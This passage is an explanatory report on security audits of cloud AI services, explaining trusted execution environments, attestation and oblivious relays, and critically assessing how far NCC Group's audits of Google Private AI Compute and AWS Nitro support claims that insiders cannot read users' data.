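# Security audits of proprietary cloud AI services: scope, insider threats and stated limits

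## How a cloud AI service handles private data, and what an audit of it involves

A cloud AI service runs a trained model on computers in a data centre and answers requests that people send from their phones and laptops. These requests often contain private information, such as symptoms, contracts and family messages. Some companies promise that nobody except the user can read them, not even the company's own engineers. Outsiders cannot easily check this promise, because the company controls the machines and keeps much of the software secret. Some companies therefore hire security firms to examine the system and publish a report.

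A security audit of a cloud AI service examines the AI serving system, meaning the servers, software and chips that receive a user's request, run the model on it and return the answer. Much of the difficulty comes from privileged insiders, the employees and contractors whose work gives them access to the system's code, machines, keys or buildings, whereas an outside hacker has to steal that access first.

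### The path of one request

Suppose someone asks an assistant on a phone to explain a blood test. The phone sends the question to a relay, a server that passes messages on. The relay forwards it to the company's front-end server, which checks that the sender may use the service. A scheduler then picks a machine with spare capacity. The machine's ordinary processor (CPU) turns the text into numbers and sends them to an accelerator, a chip built for neural network arithmetic. The accelerator combines them with the model's weights, the billions of numbers the model has learned, to produce the answer, which returns along the same route.

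Companies routinely encrypt data while it travels and while it sits on a disk. The gap is the time when a program is working on it, since the model needs readable input. As ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) points out, a cloud operator can ordinarily read the memory of its customers' virtual machines without restriction. (ANSSI is the French cybersecurity agency; a virtual machine is a simulated computer, one of several that share a physical one.)

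Without special protection, many people could read the question about the blood test. The relay's operator can read it if the phone encrypts it only as far as the relay. If the encryption extends to the front end, the front end's administrators can read the question and see the sender's account name beside it. The scheduler needs little more than the size of the job, but its administrators can read the question too if the front end passes on the whole request. On the chosen machine, anyone who controls the hypervisor, the program that divides the hardware into virtual machines, can copy the memory that holds the text. The text then travels over the wiring between the CPU and the accelerator, where a technician could attach a device, and the accelerator's debugging features can dump its memory. Error logs and caches may keep copies after the answer is sent.

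### Protections along the path

An oblivious relay, run by an organisation other than the AI company, separates the sender's identity from the text of a request. The phone encrypts the request so that the relay cannot read it. Under *Oblivious HTTP*, the internet standard by Thomson and Wood, the relay's operator learns the phone's network address but not the text, while the operator of the gateway behind it learns the text but not the address. The standard requires separate operators because anyone who ran both could link the address to the text. In an AI service, the front end can act as the gateway, and a second layer of encryption can keep the text encrypted until it reaches the machine that runs the model. Observers may still match messages on either side of the relay by their timing, and a request that contains the user's name still identifies the user.

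The front end still has to turn away people without a subscription, but an account name would identify the user whom the relay is meant to hide. The phone can present a blinded token instead. It disguises a random number, the company checks the account and signs the disguised number, and the phone then removes the disguise. The signature remains valid, but the company cannot match the finished token to the account. Davidson, Iyengar and Wood (2024), in *The Privacy Pass Architecture*, describe this use for subscribers who reach a service through Oblivious HTTP. They also explain that the company can link tokens to people if it sees their network addresses or quietly gives each user a different signing key.

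The relay and the token together support non-targetability, which means that an attacker cannot single out one user without attacking the whole system. If neither the front end nor the scheduler can identify who sent a request, an attacker who has taken over a single machine cannot steer a particular person's requests to it.

On the machine itself, the main defence is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates and encrypts a program's memory so that the machine's operator cannot read it. The processor decrypts data from memory with a key reserved for that program, the program works on the readable data inside the TEE, and the processor encrypts the result before returning it to memory. An administrator who copies the memory therefore gets ciphertext. Developers can also run a whole virtual machine inside a TEE, as a confidential virtual machine (CVM). They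 then don't have to rewrite their software, but the protected area includes an entire operating system and any flaws it has.

The protection also has to cover the accelerator. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes two ways to do this. Some accelerators have their own TEE and decrypt the data inside the chip. Engineers can also attach an accelerator without a TEE to the CPU's protected area, but the data then crosses the connection unencrypted, and the guide calls this approach "not airtight".

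This protects the user only if the phone can verify that a TEE is present and which program runs in it. Remote attestation is a signed statement from the hardware on both points. When the software loads, the hardware computes a measurement, a cryptographic hash that identifies the exact software, since changing even one character of the program changes the hash. The hardware puts the measurement into a report with the processor's model and firmware version, and signs the report with a key held inside the chip. The chip's manufacturer has signed that key, so the phone can trace the signature back to the manufacturer. The report can also include an encryption key, which the phone uses to encrypt the question so that only that TEE can read it.

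An attacker might record a genuine report and present it later from a compromised machine. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues give several remedies in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. In one, the checking party sends a random number that the hardware must include in what it signs. ANSSI raises the harder problem that the machine's operator can load more code after the hardware has taken its measurement, so designers need a chain in which each piece of software checks the next before starting it.

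Attestation lets the phone verify which software a machine is running, but not whether that software leaks data. The phone needs a list of acceptable measurements, and the company being checked often writes that list. A transparency log, which limits what the company can do, is an append-only record, public or internal, of the software versions approved to run. The phone refuses any machine whose measurement is not in the log. To run a version that copies out users' questions, the company would have to add that version to the log. If the log is public, outsiders could notice the entry, but a hash alone would not show them what the software does. For that they need the program itself and preferably a reproducible build, which lets them compile published source code into exactly the program that is deployed.

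The trusted computing base is everything that must behave correctly for the security claim to hold. Here it includes the processor and accelerator with their firmware, the software inside the TEE, and the code on the phone that checks the attestation. The scheduler and the hypervisor don't need to be trusted for secrecy, although their operators can still shut the service down. A smaller trusted computing base leaves less to go wrong and less to audit, but it can still fail. ANSSI notes that researchers have regularly broken TEEs in the ten years since the technology appeared, and concludes that TEEs make attacks harder but are not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks.

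### Three insider threats and two assets

A company has to give some of its staff access to its systems. Google explains, in a description of its server hardware last updated in September 2024, that technicians must handle machines to repair them and that developers and support engineers need access to maintain the software. What an insider can do with that access depends heavily on who else is involved.

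A rogue employee, or an outsider who has stolen an employee's account, has only the permissions of that employee's job. The usual defence is multi-party control, which requires a second person to approve any sensitive action. Google relies on it to keep any single account from doing serious harm.

Employees who collude can defeat that defence. If a software change needs an author and one reviewer, two people are enough. Auditors who consider collusion have to ask how many people an attack needs, in which roles, and whether those people could also erase the traces.

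The company as a whole poses a separate threat, because its managers may decide to read users' data or a government may force them to. They can appoint the reviewers, rewrite the software and sign the new version. The only remaining limits are those outside the company's control, such as a relay that another firm runs, a chip that another firm makes, or a log that the public can read. ANSSI doubts that such limits are effective in ordinary cloud products. It holds that a provider's "confidential" service stays fully under the provider's control and that users can never meaningfully attest it. A service can try to meet that objection by publishing its software and letting the phone check the measurements.

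Designers and auditors record their choices among these attackers in a threat model, which lists the attackers, abilities and attacks that a system is and is not meant to withstand. MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026), a public draft from an American non-profit research organisation, is a good example. It includes a malicious insider at the cloud provider who has full control of the hypervisor, the network and the disks, and a provider whose own attestation-checking service is compromised or coerced. It excludes physical attacks on the chips, on the grounds that the provider's physical security deals with them.

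That exclusion is reasonable when the attacker is a lone administrator working from a desk, but circular when the attacker is the company as a whole, because the company employs the guards. Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025) observe in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* that attestation carries no information about who is hosting a CVM. A genuine chip in a guarded hall and one on an attacker's workbench can both give valid answers, so the phone cannot tell them apart. MITRE also lists residual risks, which remain even when the protections work as designed and the reported flaws are fixed. They include undiscovered side channels, which leak data through indirect signs such as the timing of a computation.

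An insider may be after users' data or the model weights, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic stress that a system can protect one without the other. Users' data belongs to the users and must be kept from others, including the company. The weights belong to the company, which wants to keep them from thieves, the cloud provider that hosts them and most of its own staff. To protect the weights, a company can store them encrypted and have a key service release the key only to a TEE that passes attestation. Anyone allowed to edit that release rule can, in effect, decrypt the weights. A measure that protects the weights can also expose users' data. Detailed logs help a company catch someone stealing weights, but if they include the text of requests, they give insiders another place to read it.

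### What auditors do, and for whom

The US standards institute's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) divides security assessment into testing, examination and interviewing, and warns that no single technique gives a full picture. Audits of AI serving systems use these methods in four common forms.

| Form | What the auditors work on | What it can show | What it can miss |
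|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture review | Design documents, talks with engineers | Flaws in the plan, such as a key that one person controls | Places where the built system departs from the plan |
| Source code review | The program's text | Specific errors, down to the line | A running program built from other code |
| Testing of running systems | A live system or a test copy | That a given attack works | Attacks nobody tried |
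| Review of controls against a standard | Policies, access lists, samples of past approvals | Whether staff followed the rules | Rules that are too weak, cases outside the sample |

An auditor may read every line of the source code and find nothing wrong, even though someone who controls the build computer has added code to the finished program. If the build is reproducible, the auditor can check for this by compiling the source code and comparing the result with the finished program.

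The company under audit usually pays for it. In NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide*, which covers the British cybersecurity centre's scheme for approved testers, the customer is the organisation that contracts with the testing firm. The users whose data is at stake are not a party to the contract. NCC Group's *The seven phases of a penetration test*, a consultancy's guide to buying these authorised attempts to break in, advises clients to decide what they want tested, and why, before approaching a tester. One possible reason is to reassure customers. The client may also control who reads the result. Under MHCLG's *How to do penetration tests*, a British ministry's guidance for its own systems, staff give the testers the access they need and a list of approved recipients for the report. These arrangements don't make the findings false, but they give the client a large say in which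 questions the auditors ask.

A search for flaws could continue indefinitely, so the auditors and their client agree on the price and the amount of work beforehand. This gives the audit a deadline that attackers don't have. Auditors measure the work in person-days (one auditor working for one day), so three auditors working for two five-day weeks make 30 person-days.

The auditors also examine only one version of the system, and the company may release another a week later. If the auditors publish the measurement of the software they examined, others can use attestation to check whether that software is still running. But any update produces a new measurement, and nobody has audited the updated software.

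### The parts of a published report

The report on a hypothetical audit of the blood-test assistant would open with the scope, which is the set of components, versions, dates and attacks that the audit covers. The scope might be one version of the server software and the phone's attestation check, tested from 2 to 13 March. Exclusions are what the client and auditors agreed to leave out, which might include physical attacks and the relay company's servers. Limitations are obstacles to the work within the scope. For example, the company may have withheld the source code of some firmware, or the test machines may have lacked accelerators.

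The findings follow, each with a severity and a status. Suppose the phone accepts an attestation report that is a week old. The auditors rate this high because an attacker could replay a report from before a break-in. The company corrects the check, and the auditors test it again and mark the finding as fixed. Suppose also that two engineers can together approve a new software version. The auditors rate this medium, and the company accepts the risk and changes nothing. That rating depends on the threat model, and if the client had asked the auditors to consider only a lone employee, they might not have reported the matter. Readers should also check what "fixed" means, since some auditors retest a repair and others only record the client's statement that it was made.

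The auditors conclude with an overall judgement, generally in their own words, whereas formal assurance reports use set types of opinion. After thirty person-days of searching, they could fairly write, "We found no way for one employee to read users' data." A claim that employees cannot read users' data would be too broad, because it would also cover the two engineers, the excluded physical attacks and every attack that the auditors had no time to try.

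## Google Private AI Compute: what the auditors examined and what they took on trust

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 so that phones could use AI models too large to run on a phone. Phones can send it very private data, including encrypted messages, sound from the user's surroundings and the contents of the screen. Google promises in its technical brief for the launch, *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), that this data is "not available to anyone other than the user, including Google". The consultancy NCC Group had examined the system for Google earlier that year. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) is the public account of how the system works and what the consultants checked.

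### From the phone to the chip and back

Before a phone can send a request, it must show that it is a genuine device and has not used the service too often. Its manufacturer built a certificate into the hardware. The phone uses it to sign a new certificate, which includes a random number from Google's issuance server, and sends the new certificate to the server with a blinded token. The server checks the certificate and the phone's usage, signs the token and returns it.

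The phone presents the token to an oblivious relay, run by either Cloudflare or Fastly, which hides the phone's network address from Google. The phone then repeats the token exchange for the session it is opening with Google's server.

The phone sets up an encrypted channel through the relay using Oak Session, an open-source protocol derived from the public Noise framework. The channel ends at Google's front-end server, which identifies the request as a job for an AI model and forwards it to the orchestration pipeline. The pipeline picks a machine on the hardened TPU platform, where the model runs on tensor processing units (TPUs), accelerators that Google designs. The answer goes back to the pipeline and then to the safety modules, which filter it against Google's policies and check it for copyrighted material before it returns to the phone.

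The front end, the pipeline and the safety modules each consist of many servers. They run in TEEs provided by SEV-SNP, a feature of AMD processors, and communicate with each other over ALTS, Google's in-house protocol for encrypted connections.

The TPU platform works differently. Google describes its properties as "comparable to a typical TEE", without quite calling it a TEE, and states that nobody can open a command line on it. Outsiders have little basis for judging that comparison. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* looked for public details of how Google extended confidential computing to TPUs and found few. In November 2026 Google and AMD announced what they called the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. That product is for cloud customers, so the announcement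 doesn't establish how much the hardware enforced on the earlier platform behind Private AI Compute.

### A chain of trust that runs through Google

In the 2025 version of Private AI Compute, Google's internal systems compared the server's measurement with a list of approved software, and the phone relied on the result rather than making the comparison itself.

As Anderson and colleagues describe it, the phone's software contains a fixed public key, and only someone who can use the matching private key can decrypt what the phone sends. The private key sits in Keystore, a Google service that holds keys and uses them on behalf of other programs. When a request arrives, the front-end server must have Keystore decrypt it. Keystore does so only if the server presents an authorisation token signed by Borg Prime, the central system that manages every task on Google's network. Borg Prime issues the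 token after checking the front end's attestation report, which shows that genuine hardware is running the expected software. Keystore itself does not check the hardware's signature on that report.

The servers behind the front end follow a similar procedure without Keystore. Each generates a key pair when it starts. Borg Prime checks the server's attestation and signs a statement that the public key belongs to a genuine TEE running a particular program. Two servers exchange these statements when they open an ALTS connection, so each can reject an impostor.

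A supporting certification authority called MPCA distributes the root public keys that servers need to check Borg Prime's signatures. Another supporting service, the Time Service, keeps the servers' clocks in agreement, because a server with the wrong time might accept an expired Borg Prime token.

In its brief, Google describes the process slightly differently, saying that it gives a secret key to servers that pass attestation. In both accounts, a phone can use the expected key to verify that Google's systems approved the server, but not to identify the program the server is running. Google describes this attestation as "internal-facing".

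Anderson and colleagues conclude that user data can leak only if Borg Prime, Keystore or the TPU hardware allows it. The system's security therefore depends heavily on these three components.

### One hundred person-days

Ten consultants audited the system remotely in 100 person-days, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025). They spent 21 of those days reviewing the architecture in April and May. Between June and September they spent 20 on the Oak Session library and the encryption between servers, and another 44 on the front-end server, the relay, the transparency log, crash dumps, administrators' access and outbound connections. They spent the remaining 15 producing and reviewing the public summary.

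The depth varied a great deal from one part of the system to another.

| Part of the system | What NCC Group did |
|---|---|
| Front-end server | Read all of its source code |
| Oak Session library | Reviewed the source code of one identified version |
| ALTS | Checked whether programs use it correctly, but did not review its implementation |
| Oblivious relay | Studied documents, took walkthroughs, interviewed engineers |
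| Transparency log | Studied two documents and some of the cryptographic code |
| Orchestration pipeline and model server | Reviewed the architecture, use of encryption, crash settings and outbound connections |
| Safety modules and TPU platform | Reviewed the architecture |
| Borg Prime and Keystore | Described their role in the architecture |
| AMD SEV-SNP platform and phone apps | Left them out |

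The three most important components, the TPU platform, Borg Prime and Keystore, got the least scrutiny. The TPU platform was in scope for the architecture review, but Anderson and colleagues report no tests of the hardware. They explain what Borg Prime and Keystore do but report no review of their code, settings or access lists. They assert that each of the three has its own management procedures, which stop a single insider from compromising it. The published account contains no evidence about those procedures, so readers have to take the assertion on trust. It may well be true, since Google depends on Borg Prime and Keystore for much else.

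Leaving out AMD's platform has a similar effect. The TEEs are supposed to prevent administrators from accessing requests in the front end, the pipeline and the safety modules, and the auditors assumed that they work. Researchers have since attacked such hardware successfully, as a later section describes. The apps matter because they handle the data before the phone encrypts it. The fixed public key at the start of the chain also depends on software on the phone, and Anderson and colleagues write only that it "is meant to be hardcoded" there.

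The age of the evidence is also hard to establish. The auditors give the exact version of the Oak library, so anyone can compare it with the current one, but they give no version for the front-end server, even though they read all of its code.

### Code, settings and a staged crash

The evidence is strongest for the front-end server. The auditors read its full codebase and parts of the libraries it uses. They found that it does a small number of things and does them well, apart from a weakness in how it checks phones' certificates. The Oak library was harder to review. Anderson and colleagues describe the code for this part of the work as complex, in several languages and difficult to navigate, but they still examined individual functions. One of these checks that an attestation belongs to the current session, but it also reports success if there is no valid attestation to check. A valid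 attestation should never be missing in normal use, and the auditors recorded the function's behavior as a fragile spot that an error elsewhere could expose.

Anderson and colleagues describe very little testing of running software and recommend that Google arrange such testing. But that spring, the same consultancy had relied mainly on dynamic testing in a production environment when it reviewed another Google product, Confidential Space, which isolates sensitive cloud workloads (NCC Group, *Public Report*).

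The auditors came closest to a live test of Private AI Compute when they checked how it handled crashes. A program that crashes can leave a core dump, a copy of its memory that engineers use to find the fault. The copy might contain users' requests, so Google had switched core dumps off. The auditors read the configuration files for the front end, the pipeline and the model server. They lacked the permissions to go further, so Google staff shared a screen, made each program crash and showed that no dump appeared. The demonstration was reasonable, but Google chose the conditions and supplied the tools, which Anderson and colleagues acknowledge they had to trust.

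Two findings complicated the result. The model server had two settings that allowed remote core dumps, which Google said were for collecting metadata without the contents of memory. Google's crash tool also displayed the program's error messages, which would reveal a user's request if they quoted it. The auditors asked Google to demonstrate that this never happens. After receiving the report, Google replied that its software tags all processing of user data and removes everything except fixed text from the corresponding log messages. Google added that an engineer could bypass this only through changes that code review should catch, and that it could not rule out bugs. The published report includes this reply but no test of it.

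The auditors also examined the access lists that determine which administrators can run which commands. Google gave them two sets. The looser set applies while a server is starting up or under repair. According to Google, it requires a fresh installation and cannot reach data while the service is loaded. A stricter set replaces it when the service runs. Anderson and colleagues judged that the restrictions "appear appropriate", but they did not check how Google implements them. They explain that establishing whether the lists are complete and sufficient would have taken significantly more work and a better knowledge of Google's internal systems. Their judgment is weak evidence that administrators have no access, because a list can look sensible while omitting another route to the same data.

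For outbound connections, Google supplied a spreadsheet, with more than 370 entries, of the other services that the three programs were allowed to contact on 20 June 2025. The consultants quickly judged whether each service might receive private data, based on the definitions of its messages. Some links to those definitions did not work, and where a link produced several candidates, the consultants picked the most likely one. They marked some services as "Lean Yes" for privacy relevance and asked Google to look at them again.

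This review could catch a program that sends private data to the wrong service by accident. It does little to address the risk of a malicious insider because, as Google's team acknowledged to the auditors, a program written to steal data can ignore the lists.

The auditors closely examined crash settings and outbound connections in only three programs because Google's documentation states that no others process raw user data. They could not feasibly confirm this. Their description of the architecture raises some doubt, since the safety modules also receive the model's answers but are not among the three. Perhaps Google does not count an answer as "raw" data, but a summary of someone's messages can reveal as much as the messages themselves. Anderson and colleagues do not explain why the safety modules are excluded.

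### A transparency log with restricted access

Google approves each program for Private AI Compute with a signed statement called an endorsement, and records the approved programs in an internal transparency log called T-Log. It also publishes hashes of the programs in a public ledger before the programs handle any traffic. Outsiders can therefore see that a new program exists, but in 2025 they could do little more. Google said it planned to let outsiders inspect the attestation evidence, and to give wider access to code and programs, in later releases.

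The consultants worked from two Google documents on the log and its auditing procedure, and studied some of the cryptographic code. They stress that the review was not exhaustive. Several of the problems they found would make it harder to use the log to check on Google. The instructions didn't explain how to verify that an endorsement key was a legitimate Google key, so a signature from an attacker's key would pass. The sample data omitted the check that an entry also appears in Rekor, a public log. Some programs might also depend on configuration files that the log did not track, which would let someone change a program's behaviour without changing the logged program.

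A smaller flaw was in how Google's example identified a set of keys. The example joined three values with spaces and hashed the result. If the values can contain spaces, "alice bob" followed by "charlie" gives the same hash as "alice" followed by "bob charlie", so two different sets of keys could have the same identifier. The auditors thought the effect was minimal but recommended stricter rules for the values.

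The larger limitation was that auditors needed access to Google's internal systems to follow the procedure, so "only Google, and external auditors granted access by Google, can verify" whether someone had compromised a component. Google can still use the log to catch a rogue employee, but the log does little to reassure a user who distrusts the company.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, reports that in September 2026 Google published a tamper-proof public record of its server software, an updated technical brief and the results of an independent audit. Devices are to check that the software is authentic and unaltered before they send personal data. This would address the main weakness of the 2025 design for users, if outsiders can also find out what the recorded software does.

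NCC Group's work predates all of this and examined a service that erased its context at the end of each task. Google now plans to keep encrypted memories on its servers, with the keys on users' devices. The security firm Trail of Bits lists a September 2026 audit of that memory as related to its review of other Google software, *Google Longfellow* (2025).

### "Full coverage" and "reasonable coverage"

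In their executive summary, Anderson and colleagues mention several limitations in their coverage of a few components, but conclude that they achieved "reasonable coverage of all components in scope". They make a stronger claim at the start of the chapter on the front end, the relay, the log, crash dumps and outbound connections, where they say they completed everything in scope "with full coverage". But later in that chapter they describe the screen-sharing session, the unverified access lists and the quick look at 370 services.

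Only the account of the front-end server comes close to supporting the phrase "full coverage." "Full" probably refers to the work plan. For instance, Google and NCC Group agreed on a light review of the outbound connections, and the consultants completed it. They had 44 person-days for six subjects, a little over seven days each on average, which is not enough to examine a system of this size exhaustively. But someone who reads only the opening of the chapter will probably take "full coverage" as a statement about the system. The auditors' candid subsections are a better guide to what they examined.

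The auditors' claim of "reasonable coverage" in the chapter on encryption is easier to defend, though it also depends on the budget. It refers to what they could examine in the allotted time with the code that Google provided. Google made a stronger claim in its brief, saying that an external auditor had "validated that our system design meets strict privacy and security guidelines". Anderson and colleagues don't name any such guidelines; they compared the design with Google's own privacy goals and examined selected parts of the implementation.

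### The earlier review of Amazon's Nitro System

NCC Group had done a similar review at Amazon, with even less access to the technology. The virtual machines Amazon rents out run on Nitro, a proprietary combination of circuit boards, a security chip and a small hypervisor. *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the French edition of the report, assesses seven claims about Nitro. Four are that Amazon's employees have no mechanism for logging in to the host machines, reading customers' content in local storage or encrypted volumes, or reading encrypted network traffic, and that no administrative interface can reach customers' content on a host. The other three are that these interfaces always require authorisation, that they always log their use, and that hosts run only tested and signed software. The consultants read internal documents that they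 could not copy, watched shared screens, and interviewed several experienced engineers, including the lead engineer. They did no practical tests and did not evaluate the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro boards or physical security.

On this basis they found that the architecture fully supports all seven claims. They also concluded, partly because of the incentives of authorised staff, that no malicious employee, whether an operator or a Nitro developer, could slip unauthorised functions into the system. Redford and Kuan specify that all their statements about how Nitro works refer to its design. The evidence would not support such firm conclusions about the machines in Amazon's data centres. They could not attest that Amazon's information was accurate or that the company had built what it described, and they offered no assurance about later changes, whether voluntary or forced. AWS, Amazon's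 cloud division, kept part of that qualification when it quoted the finding of no gaps "as a matter of design". It then told customers that the report validated the claims about its "production hosts", which the consultants had not tested.

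## Google Private AI Compute: insider risk and the wording of the conclusion

Anderson and colleagues conclude in their executive summary that Google has "robustly limited" the risk that user data reaches outsiders or is processed unexpectedly, "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". They consider this power unavoidable and know of no commercially reasonable safeguard that Google failed to adopt. They also expect users to get a high level of protection from malicious insiders.

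The auditors' conclusion is reassuring about rogue employees, but they concede that Google as a company can read users' data. Google had promised users that nobody but them could read it, "including Google". The auditors defend the concession with an argument about chips.

### Why a chip has to read the request

An AI model computes its answer from the words of a request, so some chip has to process those words in readable form. Whoever designs or builds the chip could add a hidden channel that leaks them, and encryption elsewhere in the system wouldn't prevent this. Anderson and colleagues consider two cryptographic techniques that would, in theory, let a chip compute on data that stays unreadable.

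Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers. The phone would encrypt the request and keep the key, the server would add and multiply the encrypted numbers as the model requires, and the phone would decrypt the result. A hidden channel in the chip would then leak only ciphertext. But an encrypted number takes up far more space than the original, and each operation adds a little random error. The server has to run a slow procedure regularly to clear that error before it makes the result wrong.

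Multi-party computation divides the data among several companies. As a toy example, suppose the private number is 7. The phone picks a random number, say 12, and sends 12 to one company and −5 to another, so neither can work out the 7 from its own share. If the model has to triple the number, the companies calculate 36 and −15, and the phone adds these to get 21. Multiplying two private numbers is harder because the companies have to exchange messages each time. Language models do such multiplications constantly when they compare different parts of a text. The secrecy also fails if enough companies pool their shares.

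The auditors rule out fully homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation as too slow. They say homomorphic encryption is "many orders of magnitude" short of the efficiency that AI needs, and that multi-party computation is infeasible in practice. Both can handle small jobs such as producing a digital signature, but running a modern model takes millions to billions of times more computation. That figure compares only the sizes of the two jobs. The auditors give no measured speed for a model running on encrypted data, so it is hard to judge how far short the techniques fall.

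If, for example, encryption slowed a one-second answer by a factor of a million, the user would wait more than eleven days. A factor of a thousand would mean a wait of about 17 minutes, which is useless for a live assistant but perhaps tolerable for summarizing a confidential contract. Even a much smaller slowdown would be expensive for Google. Its technical brief describes infrastructure that can serve millions of queries per second, and a tenfold slowdown would require roughly ten times as many chips.

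The premise is therefore plausible for a large commercial assistant, but it is a judgement about how much overhead is practical at a particular date. The auditors go too far when they call Google's power "logically unavoidable", since they have just described two techniques that would remove it, though with added overhead.

### From the builder of the chip to the owner of the software

Users have to trust the maker of any chip that must read their data, but that maker need not also run the service. In Private AI Compute, Google designs the TPU, runs the data centres and approves the software. Apple divided these roles when it extended its private AI service to Google's data centres in 2026. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that Apple devices trust only software that Apple has approved, whoever hosts the machines. Google therefore cannot replace that software on its own.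 Google's newer TPU 8tx system, which TechRadar reports combines Google's chips with AMD processors, divides the roles less, because the model still runs on a chip that Google designed.

The auditors give an example of how Google could use its power: it could make Borg Prime issue fraudulent tokens to a modified front-end server, which would also send a copy of users' data to an outside system. This would be much easier than hiding a channel in a chip, because engineers would have to add the channel before the factory made the chips, and it would stay in them for others to discover. They could install a modified program far more quickly and remove it afterwards.

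Users have to trust the chip's designer because the service must process readable data. That need doesn't explain why one internal system can approve a modified front end without any outsider noticing, which was Google's design choice. Anderson and colleagues defend the design on the grounds that users must trust Google anyway and that it reuses security procedures already in place on Google's internal network. Those are sensible engineering reasons, but they don't make the software route unavoidable.

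### Three components joined by "or"

According to the auditors, user data can get out only if Borg Prime, Keystore or the TPU hardware allows it. If Borg Prime issued a token to a modified front end, Keystore would decrypt requests for that server as for any other. If Keystore did not check tokens, an impostor server could get requests decrypted without Borg Prime's approval. The TPU processes readable text, so compromised hardware could expose it even if Borg Prime and Keystore worked correctly. An attacker would not have to subvert all three components, but might still need to divert traffic to the impostor server.

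Suppose, for illustration, that an insider has a 1% chance per year of subverting Borg Prime, 1% for Keystore and 10% for the TPU hardware. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one is subverted is 1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.90), or about 11.8%. The weakest component largely determines this total. Halving the TPU risk lowers it to 6.9%, while halving both of the other risks lowers it only to 10.9%. If an attacker had to subvert all three, the chance would be 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.10, or one in 100,000.

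If the attacker needs only one of the three, the risk is between 10% and 12%, whether or not the three risks are independent. Independence matters much more if the attacker needs all three, because a shared weakness could raise the risk from one in 100,000 to as much as one in 100. A design that required several approvals would therefore need them to come from separate teams, or preferably separate companies.

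These numbers are invented, and outsiders have no data for estimating the real ones. The auditors also left AMD's processors, which they assumed to work, off their list. If the processors' protection failed, an administrator might copy readable requests from the front end's memory without involving Borg Prime, Keystore or the TPU.

### Between one insider and the whole company

Anderson and colleagues are confident about insiders because, they assert, separate procedures protect each of the three components from a lone attacker. They report no evidence for this. Google uses Borg Prime and Keystore widely, which gives it strong reasons to guard them but also means that many engineers may need to maintain them.

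But even if the assertion is correct, the conclusion doesn't follow. The auditors move from "no single insider can do this" to "only Google as a whole organization can", and leave out every group in between. If a fraudulent token required two engineers and a manager, those three people would be neither a lone attacker nor Google as a whole. They might be acting for money or for a foreign government, or be the only employees told about a secret court order. The auditors don't explain who would have to agree before a decision counted as the whole organization's.

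The design goal described in the audit is narrower than the audit's conclusion. The goal is that a rogue system administrator should be unable to obtain private data, even by abusing control of the hypervisor on any number of servers. This is demanding, but it covers only an attacker acting alone. Some of the safeguards are plainly designed for the same case. For instance, access to crash dumps requires dual control, which two colluding employees can satisfy.

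Google claims more in its brief, which lists protections against "any single or coordinated insider access". The audit gives little support for "coordinated" except at the relay, where the auditors considered insiders working together and even all of Google as the attacker. For the rest of the system, it would be more informative to know how many people an attack would take, and in which jobs. Collusion also became an issue in the audits of WhatsApp Private Processing.

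### Linking people to requests by their timing

The oblivious relay and the blinded tokens are supposed to prevent Google from working out who sent a request, but timing can partly defeat them. The issuance server receives a phone's certificate but not its request, and the server that handles the request doesn't receive the sender's identity. Someone who can see the times of contact at both servers can look for visits and requests that fit together. If only one person is using the service at that moment, the match is certain.

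Anderson and colleagues explain that the four-step connection procedure makes this easier, because each step narrows the period in which the request could have arrived. Google's brief describes its tokens as "cacheable", and if a phone fetched them hours in advance, the timing would reveal much less. But according to the auditors, the phone must contact the issuance server again whenever the user submits a new prompt.

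The auditors call timing attacks the most prominent risk to users' privacy because Google would be unlikely to detect them and a lone insider could, at least conceptually, carry them out. The insider would need a privileged position on the network and would have to single out one person in heavy traffic. A successful attack would reveal only which phone sent a given request, not the text of the request. The danger is greatest if a server that handles readable requests has also been compromised, which is the situation the relay is meant to protect against.

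Google replies that the risk is theoretical because many people use the system at once, which creates enough noise to hide each user. The auditors largely accept this, but they understood that Google was also developing a mitigation, and they recommend further anonymisation. They give examples of users whom the noise hides poorly, such as someone who regularly uploads large documents or always sends two requests at once.

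Suppose, for example, that a million phones use the service equally often, and 200 phones besides the sender's fit the timing of one unusually large request. The sender is hard to identify within that group. If the same person sends a similar request the next day, and 200 other phones again fit, each of the first 200 has only a one in 5,000 chance of fitting again. On average, only 0.04 other phones would fit both times, so the sender would probably be the only candidate left. An observer would have to recognise that the two requests are related. This is usually impossible because sessions leave no link between them, but an unusual size or rhythm can reveal the connection.

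Google's encryption does not pad messages to a standard length, so someone who cannot decrypt a request can still see how long the request and its answer are. The auditors regard this leak as generally harmless by itself and suggest padding for especially sensitive uses. They add that the timing of a request can also reveal information, for example when a phone sends a request for a summary just after a call.

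### A court order to two companies

The relay keeps Google from learning users' network addresses, even if the entire company tries to. But Google and the relay's operator, Cloudflare or Fastly, could connect a request to its sender if they worked together.

Anderson and colleagues list four obstacles to this. The relay operator would be breaking its contract with Google, most attackers would find it prohibitively difficult to compromise both companies, discovery would damage both companies' reputations, and Google's technical controls would still make the text hard to obtain. They consider a court order the most likely way for it to happen.

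Most of these obstacles offer little protection against a court order. Companies can't normally rely on a private contract to refuse a valid order, and if both companies comply, nobody has to break into either. A secrecy requirement could also keep their compliance from being discovered and harming their reputations. The technical controls remain, but Google as a whole organisation can override them.

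Google's published response to the findings doesn't address collusion. Based on Google's plans, the auditors expect that once it can prove to outsiders which programs its servers run, even collusion under a court order will probably be detectable. This is true of a modified front end that copies out requests, but it is less convincing for the relay operator's part in the collusion, because the operator could hand over connection records without any change to Google's software.

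### Sensitive text in error output

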